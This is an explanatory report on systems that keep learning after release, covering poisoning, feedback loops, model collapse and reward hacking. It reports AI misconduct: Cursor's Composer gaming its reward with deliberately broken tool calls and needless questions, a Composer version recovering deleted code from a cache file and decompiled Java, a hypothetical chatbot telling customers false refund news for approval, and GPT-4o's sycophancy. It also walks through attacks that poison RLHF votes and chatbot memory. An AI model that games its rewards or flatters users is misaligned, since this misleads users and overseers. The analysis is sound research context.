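The researchers also tried two defences. The first tested each message before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing their mistakes. It caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It missed the narrow attack because that attack harmed only one message, which had not arrived yet. The second defence adjusted the cut-offs between spam and legitimate mail. This protected legitimate mail but left almost all spam in the "unsure" category, so users would have had to sort it.

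Fixed weights would have prevented both attacks. However, the attacks did not require instant learning. The researchers assumed that the company retrained its filter periodically, for example once a week. Such a delay helps only if someone uses the time to inspect the new data.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft took it offline within a day because of its racist and sexist messages. The usual account is that Tay learned them from the public.

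Microsoft gave a narrower explanation. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised two days later in a blog post quoted in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Neither Lee nor the spokesperson claimed in these statements that Tay had learned to be racist.

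That idea came partly from Microsoft's marketing. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, published in *Fortune* the day after the launch, Ingram (2016) called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

Some of Tay's offensive posts required no learning. According to the News-Letter, when a user tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay, the bot posted whatever text came with it. A fixed model with this feature would have done the same. The remedy was to remove the feature or check the text before posting it.

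eWeek describes Tay as parroting users at first and eventually producing offensive messages of its own. Those messages could have come from lasting changes to the model, from the current conversation or from its original training data. Microsoft appears never to have disclosed which it was, whether Tay's weights changed while it was online, or how many of the offensive posts were dictated by users. Fixed weights would not have prevented the dictated posts, and nobody outside Microsoft can say whether they would have prevented the rest. Tay is therefore rather weak evidence for the fear people most often use it to illustrate, that users will corrupt a system that keeps learning after deployment.

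A filter on a chatbot's output covers only the subjects its makers have thought of. Microsoft's engineers had suppressed Tay's racist and sexist remarks by 30 March, when the company accidentally put it back online during a test. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it then posted about drugs.

### BlenderBot 3, helpers and trolls

Meta was more careful when it opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with web search and a long-term memory, to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the bot in its full title as one that "continually learns", but notes in a footnote that "the model is not updated online". Meta collected conversations and ratings, and planned to retrain the model on them in large batches. The delay gave the researchers a chance to remove bad data before it affected anyone.

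In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used simulated helpers and trolls to train a model to tell safe messages from abusive ones. Each experiment used 200 messages from roughly 20 simulated users, who labelled their own messages as safe or unsafe. Helpers labelled everything correctly, while the trolls, who made up half the users, misbehaved in various ways.

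The researchers' filters trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and flagged labels that differed from its predictions as suspicious. A single mismatch may be the model's mistake, but if eight of a user's ten labels differ from the predictions, sabotage or carelessness is more likely. The most successful filter first removed users with too many mismatches, then removed suspicious labels from the users who remained. The table shows the final model's error rate.

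| Behaviour of half the users | No filter | Remove suspicious labels | Remove suspicious users and labels | Remove every false label (needs perfect knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are helpers | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Give the wrong label most of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only disguised abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

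Filtering by user cut the damage from the ordinary trolls by more than half, but made results one percentage point worse when every user was honest. It failed against the trolls in the last row, whose abuse contained no obvious bad words. Five of the six filters tested did worse against these trolls than no filter, and the sixth did the same as no filter. Every filter relied on the rest of the data to detect false labels, but here the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse.

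The trolls in these experiments were synthetic, and half is a high proportion of users to be trolls. Ju and colleagues also checked 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations and found that considering a user's other messages again made troll-like ones easier to spot. They did not study repeated rounds of learning, so their results cannot show whether the remaining errors would build up or be corrected over time.

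The sequel, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), collected over 353,000 conversations from the public site. About 30% of participants were hostile or sent toxic messages, though the researchers admit that their cutoff was fairly arbitrary. Users' ratings were also noisy. Paid reviewers judged 46% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate to be good. Some of those users may have been trolls, and others may have had different standards.

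The researchers then trained a separate model to judge whether a reply was good. Trained on users' ratings alone, it was 80.7% accurate. Removing unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%, whereas training on the paid reviewers' labels raised it to 88.8%.

With these methods, the retrained chatbot gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%, so a system can improve by learning from a partly hostile public. But in tests on a smaller version of the bot, training only on replies rated good or bad reduced the share of safe responses in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding examples of safe responses to such conversations raised the share above 99%.

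BlenderBot 3's weights did not change during a conversation, but hostile users could still provoke it. It gave inappropriate replies 2.4% of the time in hostile conversations and 0.6% of the time in ordinary ones. As long as a model's weights stay fixed, however, one user's provocations cannot affect the next user through the weights.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights to make answers that people prefer more likely. Some of the preferences come from ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These clicks seem harmless because users can only rate answers, not write them, and one person's votes are a tiny share of the total.

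*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single simulated user made a model choose false statements more often, using only prompts and votes on the replies. The researchers, from MIT and IBM, trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which came from the attacker. The share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%.

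Adding honest votes did little to dilute the false ones. With about 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because the attacker's votes all push in the same direction while the honest ones concern other subjects. Likewise, giving the spam filter ten times as much mail made almost no difference because the extra messages were not about invoices.

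The effect was much smaller when the model had to answer in its own words. Its answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news reverted to what they had been before the attack, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. A second common training method produced false answers to only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper calls this effect "comparable", but it looks considerably weaker.

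Computer code was the worrying exception. With just 200 poisoned ratings, a particular security flaw appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. According to the researchers, the model could already write both the safe and the unsafe version of the program, and the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write. It may be easier to reinforce a bad behavior that a model is already capable of than to teach it a new falsehood.

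All of this happened in a laboratory, on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. Another reason for caution is that votes affect a model less directly and less predictably than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of reinforcement learning, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out. An attacker who changes some votes may not get the behaviour he wanted, though he may still do damage.

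Fixed weights would have prevented the attack. Limiting how many votes count from one account might have prevented it too, though a limit works less well if the attacker can open many accounts. Companies normally retrain in batches, so they can also test each new version before release. Those tests need to cover more than general ability, because the poisoned models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

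### False notes in persistent memory

An attacker can also corrupt the notes a chatbot keeps, without changing its weights. In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a document he had prepared could make Google's Gemini save false facts about its user, which then affected later conversations. Google rated the risk as low, partly because the attacker first had to trick someone into having Gemini process the document.

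Fixing the weights does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attack does not change them. The damage is usually limited to one person's account, whereas poisoned votes can affect every user of the next model. But if all the agents in a company share a memory, one false note in it can mislead all of them, with no delay for retraining.

The defences belong at the point where the system saves a note. The software can ask the user before it saves anything from a document or web page, record where each note came from and make notes easy to delete. In 2022, BlenderBot 3 had a simple version of this, a "Look Inside" button that let users see what the bot had stored in its long-term memory. Such a display is also useful when a note is wrong by accident.

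### Grok's extremist posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Like Tay before it, Grok seemed to have picked up the views of its worst users. xAI's first statement could have encouraged that reading. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the company said that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model".

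A few days later xAI gave a different explanation, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprints. xAI blamed an update to the software that prepares the bot's input, which it said was "independent of the underlying language model". It wrote that for 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated line, accidentally added to Grok's hidden instructions, led it to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering.

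On this account, Grok had not learned anything. Users' posts influenced it through its context, and the influence ended when xAI removed the code. Keeping the weights fixed would not have helped, because they had not changed. Reviewing the new instructions or testing them on some extremist posts might have helped.

The account comes from the company responsible, and no outsider appears to have verified it. It also omits the role of the model's training. PolitiFact attributes Grok's repeated problems to its training material as well as its instructions, and the model must have been able to write such posts before an instruction led it to do so. But that ability would have come from training before release, so it would not make this a case of learning from users.

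Grok 4, a newer version, had no surname. When people asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer, according to xAI's explanation of 15 July (quoted in Willison, 2025). The chatbot's earlier behaviour had affected the newer version's answers through web search, without any change to its weights. xAI dealt with the problem by rewriting the instructions.

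## Learning from the results of its own decisions

A learning system can go wrong even if nobody feeds it bad examples. When people act on its predictions, they change what happens next, and the system learns from the results. This is called a feedback loop. Grok 4 picked up a surname through a small feedback loop involving web search. Researchers worry more about loops involving police, loan and hospital records, where the system's influence on the data is harder to see.

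### Two districts with equal crime

A hypothetical town has two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. By chance, the police records start with 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. Each day the department sends out one patrol, and its software picks the district at random in proportion to the recorded crimes, so A has a 60% chance on the first day. Wherever the patrol goes, it finds and records one crime.

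After the first day, the expected count for A is 6.6 out of 11, which is still 60%. The same calculation applies every later day, so on average the share stays at 60% instead of moving towards the correct 50%. More data doesn't help, because the software determines where the data are collected. If the department had tossed a fair coin each morning instead, the initial error would have almost vanished after 90 patrols, leaving a record of about 51 to 49.

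If the department sends every patrol to the district with the higher count, A gets all 90 patrols, and the record becomes 96 to 4.

Software that never updated its records would also have sent all 90 patrols to A, but its record would still be 6 to 4, which is plainly thin evidence. The learning version produces a record that looks overwhelming, although it contains nothing new about B, and this makes the mistake much harder to question.

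*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such loops by treating the records as an urn with balls of two colours. Drawing a ball sends a patrol to that district, and each crime the patrol finds adds a ball of the same colour. The analysis shows that although A's share averages 60% across towns, in any one town it fluctuates at first and then settles at a random level. With starting counts of 6 and 4, the standard deviation of that level is about 15 percentage points, and in roughly one town in four B ends up with more patrols than A. With starting counts of 600 and 400, nearly every town would stay close to 60%.

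The result is more extreme if the districts differ slightly. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the software eventually sends every patrol to B, but this can take a very long time. Starting from large and equal records, A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billion times (9 to the power of 10) before B got even 90% of the patrols. The shift is faster if the difference is larger or if the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, in a model where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The model ended up sending all patrols to the busier district, which had only about 57% of the estimated drug crime.

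Their correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the police visit. If 60% of patrols go to A, the software throws away 60% of the crimes that patrols find there, and 40% of those they find in B. The expected additions per day are then

A: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
B: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24,

so two equal districts add to the record equally, and the initial error fades. This wastes about half the data. Giving each record a weight that shrinks as patrols become more frequent would serve the same purpose without the waste. Neither method can rescue the department that always patrols the higher count, because it has no new records from B to weight.

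Crime reports from residents also help, because they don't depend on where police patrol. If these reports carry half the weight in the Oakland example, the researchers' formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols instead of 57%, a fairly small error. This assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere, but the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting rates differ.

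The team also tested its correction on PredPol, a commercial program then used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol's predictions varied widely from one run to the next without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct ratio with it. These tests were also simulations. They started with Oakland police records, but generated later crimes from estimates of drug use, and no real patrols followed the results.

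### When repeated retraining settles

Police patrols are one case of a more general problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. A company that retrains a performative model uses data produced under the previous version. In the notation used earlier for weights, the update is

w(t+1) = argmin over w of E[loss(z; w)], with z drawn from D(w(t)).

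Here z is one example with its outcome, E is the average, and "argmin" means the value of w that makes the average smallest. D(w(t)) is the data the world produces while the model with weights w(t) is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D would not depend on the weights.

Suppose a bank predicts that a share p of a group of borrowers will default, and charges more interest when p is higher. The extra interest pushes some borrowers into default, making the actual default rate 6% + 0.4p. The bank's first model predicts 6%, and 8.4% of the borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. The predictions of later versions approach 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

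A stable model can be accurate and still be a poor choice. When the bank predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, its average squared error is 0.09. If it had predicted no defaults and charged interest accordingly, only 6% would have defaulted and its error would have been 0.06. Retraining would never lead the bank to that prediction, because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change the data.

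Whether retraining settles depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the weights change by one unit. In the bank's case it is 0.4.
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the weights or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best weights, so the data leave little doubt about which weights are best.

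If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The distance shrinks to 0.4 of its previous value each time, from 4 points to 1.6 to 0.64. If the true default rate were 6% + 1.1p, every retraining would raise the prediction further, until the bank expected everyone to default.

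Retraining settles when people react only mildly to changes in the model and the data clearly favour one set of weights. It can also go back and forth forever. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it. The retrained app then predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0, although a constant prediction of one half would have been best. They also tested the theory on a credit-scoring simulator that used real initial data but simulated the applicants' reactions.

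*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover language models, though this doesn't prove that they will go wrong.

Later work has shown that retraining settles in more cases. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that applies to many online learners, however the world reacts. If a company kept every version of its system and picked one at random each time, the mixture would be close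 to stable. This is reassuring in theory, but the company might have to deploy a great many versions first, and some could be bad.

### Patients who survive because of the warning

This problem also occurs in hospitals, where a model's correct predictions can make its future training data misleading. Suppose 100 patients have a certain warning sign, and 40 of them would die under ordinary care. The model raises an alert, the doctors act on it, and only 10 die. If patients without the sign also die at a rate of 10%, the new records show no difference between the two groups. A model retrained on those records learns that the sign is harmless and stops raising the alert. The next year, 40 out of 100 patients with the sign die, and retraining on those records would lead the model to raise the alert again.

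In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues tested how much damage this could do. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they simulated the use of prediction models on records of 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The table gives the results as reported in I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

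| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new model to predict death | 8% to 15% of the new model's specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The second and third scenarios are easy to overlook. A doctor who prevents kidney failure may also prevent the death that would have followed, so one model's success distorts the data for another. Even if the weights in each product are fixed, a hospital can therefore create a feedback loop by building a new model on records that an older one has influenced.

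Vaid's team found no updating method that worked in every case, HealthDay (2023) reported. They recommended that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has affected. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion in theory: replacing a risk score that doctors are acting on produces a new score with the wrong probabilities.

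Retraining can also improve medical models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department data from 2018 to 2023 to predict which patients would be admitted. Retraining every six months raised the model's average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a replay like this, predictions can't affect what happens to patients, and retraining corrects for data drift as intended.

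### False alarms that come true

In the opposite loop, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns to make similar predictions.

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using data from about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The models started with a false positive rate of 0.2, so they wrongly flagged one in five of the patients who would have survived. In the worst case, doctors trusted the model completely, and every false alarm was recorded as a death.

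When the data were clean, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and then left unchanged, but with the feedback loop it did worse. False alarms grew fastest with the updating method most like online learning, which takes a single small step on only the newest data. Monitoring AUC alone would have missed the problem in one test, where it stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising. This happened because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its cutoff for high risk was in the wrong place.

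Of every 1,000 patients in these data, 100 died and 900 survived. Wrongly flagging a fifth of the survivors would produce 180 false alarms. In the worst case, all of those patients would die, and recorded deaths would rise from 100 to 280. A hospital would surely notice its death rate nearly tripling. The simulation shows the direction of the errors but gives little indication of how large they would be in practice. Adam and colleagues call it a worst-case analysis, and found that doctors who were sceptical of the model slowed the loop considerably.

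Their crudest remedy was to drop, before each update, every patient the model had flagged. It worked best, coming closest to the result they would have got by removing exactly the false labels.

The sequel, Adam, Chang and colleagues' *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), is more useful for deciding how often to retrain. Frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when developers added new data to the original training set. They were clearly worse when developers trained only on a recent window of data, because false labels soon made up a larger part of it. So at least in this feedback loop, how often the model is updated seems to matter less than whether its training data includes some from before it had any influence. More complex networks also deteriorated faster than simple ones when the initial error rate was high.

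### Loops measured in live systems

Real measurements of this feedback loop are scarce, partly because of how hospitals usually test a new model. They often run it silently first, hiding its predictions from doctors and comparing them with what happens to patients. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal this kind of error, because nobody acts on the predictions. Showing doctors the alerts for only a random selection of patients would give a clean comparison, but a hospital would struggle to justify withholding useful warnings about the rest.

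The closest thing to a live measurement in medicine comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To find out whether retraining the model would be safe, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts to see what staff had done. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

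The team then simulated retraining with values based on those observations. In the most realistic version, they assumed that an alert saved the patient about 10% of the time. For CHARTwatch, the distortion changed the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, much less than in the worst-case simulations, although the losses added up over time. This result covers one model at one hospital, and only the doctors' reactions were real, since the retraining was simulated. A model whose alerts saved more patients would distort its own data more, so a hospital would need to take more care when retraining it.

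Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the house price estimates on the property website Zillow. It found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, and in particular that overestimates inflated prices. This is a feedback loop in a real market, but Malik studied it afterwards, and nobody can rerun the sales without the website to see what the houses would have sold for.

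They also describe work by Sinha and colleagues on ratings from recommendation services, which found a bias that grew stronger where data had built up over time with a recommender present from the start. People can only rate what they have seen, and the recommender influences what they see. (Systems that learn to seek their users' approval raise further problems, which come later.)

No one appears to have made a comparable measurement of a police department's records. The mechanism of the runaway loop in predictive policing is well understood, and researchers have demonstrated it in simulation.

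### Models trained on their own output

Language models now write a good deal of the text on the internet, and developers train new models on text from the internet. Some people fear that each generation of models will learn the previous one's errors until their output is useless, a process researchers call model collapse.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times and no 2 comes up, which has about a one in six chance of happening. A new die built to match those ten rolls can never show a 2, and neither can any later die built from its rolls. Other numbers disappear in the same way, by chance. Language models have a second source of error, because they may not match even the sample they have.

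For the die, we can calculate the speed of the loss by measuring variety as the chance that two rolls differ. That chance is 83% for a fair die and averages 75% for the first copy, which was built from ten real rolls. If each new die is built from only ten rolls of the one before it, variety shrinks by an average of a tenth each time and falls to about 9% after 20 more copies. With 1,000 rolls per copy, variety would hardly change over the same period, but rare events could still be lost. An event that happens on average once in 1,000 rolls has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

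Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models behave similarly. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that training indiscriminately on model-generated text caused "irreversible defects", with rare events vanishing and the model's behaviour becoming much narrower.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred. The die example also avoids collapse if every new copy uses all the earlier rolls, including the ten real ones. Average variety falls from 75% to about 71% after 20 copies and never drops below 70%.

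But keeping the original data doesn't correct its errors. A die built from a growing pile of its own rolls behaves mathematically like the patrols that follow recorded shares. If the ten real rolls happened to include four 6s, the expected share of 6s stays at 40% unless new rolls of the real die bring it back to one in six.

Later research is mostly consistent with this. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data still ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes earlier findings that regularly adding fresh real data prevents collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) associates severe collapse with training only on data from the previous model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)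 reports a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability.

*Context Collapse* is more pessimistic about the long run, and cites theoretical results suggesting that even small amounts of synthetic data can limit what developers gain from making models larger. But it also reports the criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups, in which a developer discards all its human-written text and releases each new version without comparing it with the old one. No commercial language model is publicly known to have collapsed in this way. A gradual loss of rare knowledge and unusual styles is more plausible, and ordinary tests of ability might not detect it.

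Freezing a released model protects it from collapse but doesn't protect its successor, which will train on whatever the first model has added to the internet. Even the frozen model may not be entirely safe. *RAG Collapse* reports that a language model's responses also collapse when it looks up documents that it wrote itself, even without retraining. A company could create this loop by having its chatbot write the help pages that it later consults, and would then have the same reason as any model developer to keep the pages that people wrote.

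## Learning to satisfy the measure instead of the user

A feedback loop distorts the records a system learns from, but a system can also learn unwanted behavior from accurate records, because they measure only a stand-in for what people care about. A shop wants satisfied customers but counts clicks, and a software company wants good code but counts accepted suggestions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure in a way its designers didn't want.

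Suppose a company keeps retraining its customer service chatbot on thumbs-up clicks. Some customers ask about refunds that haven't arrived because the payment failed. If the chatbot tells them this, 30% click thumbs-up. If it says the money is on its way, 80% do, because they click before they can check their bank accounts. Customers rate the answers honestly and the company counts the clicks correctly, but training on those clicks makes the false answer more common.

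The chatbot has to give the false answer occasionally before training can reinforce it. A system that learns from millions of conversations has many chances to produce such an answer. A fixed model can have the same fault if its developer used a poor measure before release, but the fault is then already present when testers examine the model. In a system that keeps learning, the fault can appear after testing has ended.

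### Cursor Tab and the value of a suggestion

The code editor Cursor is an unusually well-described commercial example of learning from live approval. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with simplified rewards. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

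0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

So showing a suggestion increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, the threshold would be 10%, and programmers would see many more bad suggestions. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which lets the model vary its behaviour and then makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before the next training step. With over 400 million requests a day, it can release a version and collect enough data in one and a half to two hours.

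The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the gain came from interrupting people less. Acceptance seems a fairly good measure here because programmers can read a suggestion before they accept it, but it doesn't account for bugs they discover a month later.

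### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits a project on request. In March 2026 the company described how it had extended the method to this much more complicated product. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, one cycle takes about five hours:

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
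2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights, and applies the changes.
4. Automatic tests, including the company's own CursorBench, check the new version for significant regressions, meaning things it does worse than before.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

Training uses live data because a simulated programmer is never quite like a real one. It is much easier to build a realistic copy of a computer for the agent to practise on than one of the person giving it instructions.

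Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among its users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company gives neither the original rates nor the number of users. If one request in ten used to draw a complaint and the 3.13% is a relative change, the new rate would be about 9.7%. That improvement is modest, but a company that can release several versions a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

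The same training produced two faults. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

We can see why with some made-up rewards. Say that a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth

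0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6,

while a discarded call is worth 0. The table gives the same calculation for easier tasks, and adds Cursor's remedy, which was to count broken calls as failures.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Under the old rule, a broken call was the better choice on any task with less than an even chance of success, while under the new rule it is always the worse choice. The model could learn to make broken calls even though Cursor threw those examples away, because each penalty for a real attempt that fails makes real attempts at similar tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 100%, the share of broken calls then grows.

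The second fault was harder to spot because it encouraged behaviour that is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Programmers want such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the incentive to ask more had no limit. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had left the reward unchanged. They noticed the change in behaviour through monitoring and modified the reward.

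Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also more likely to be caught, because real users who need to finish their work will complain. This is partly right, but complaints help only if they reach the training program. In the first fault they could not, because Cursor was discarding the examples that would have annoyed people. The company also says that a better score must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of these cases the reward failed to do so.

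Cursor is the only source for this, and no outsider appears to have checked the gains or the faults. The company does not say how many people worked with the faulty versions or for how long. It had much more reason to report gains than to invent faults, so its account of the faults is probably more reliable.

The same problem can occur in practice tasks that involve no live users. For a later version, Cursor took working programs, deleted a feature and had the model rebuild it. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a programming interface.

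### GPT-4o's flattering update

The best-known case of a chatbot that learned to please its users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

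OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that focusing too much on short-term feedback had produced "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more detailed.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the handling of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

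Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.7. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins:

frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62.

Now suppose another new signal, also weighted at 20%, happens to favour flattery just as much. The main signal's share falls to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60. An engineer who tested either signal separately would have found no problem.

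OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. A small trial suggested that ordinary users liked the new version. However, such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal used in training, so they were poorly suited to showing that the signal was misleading.

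Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

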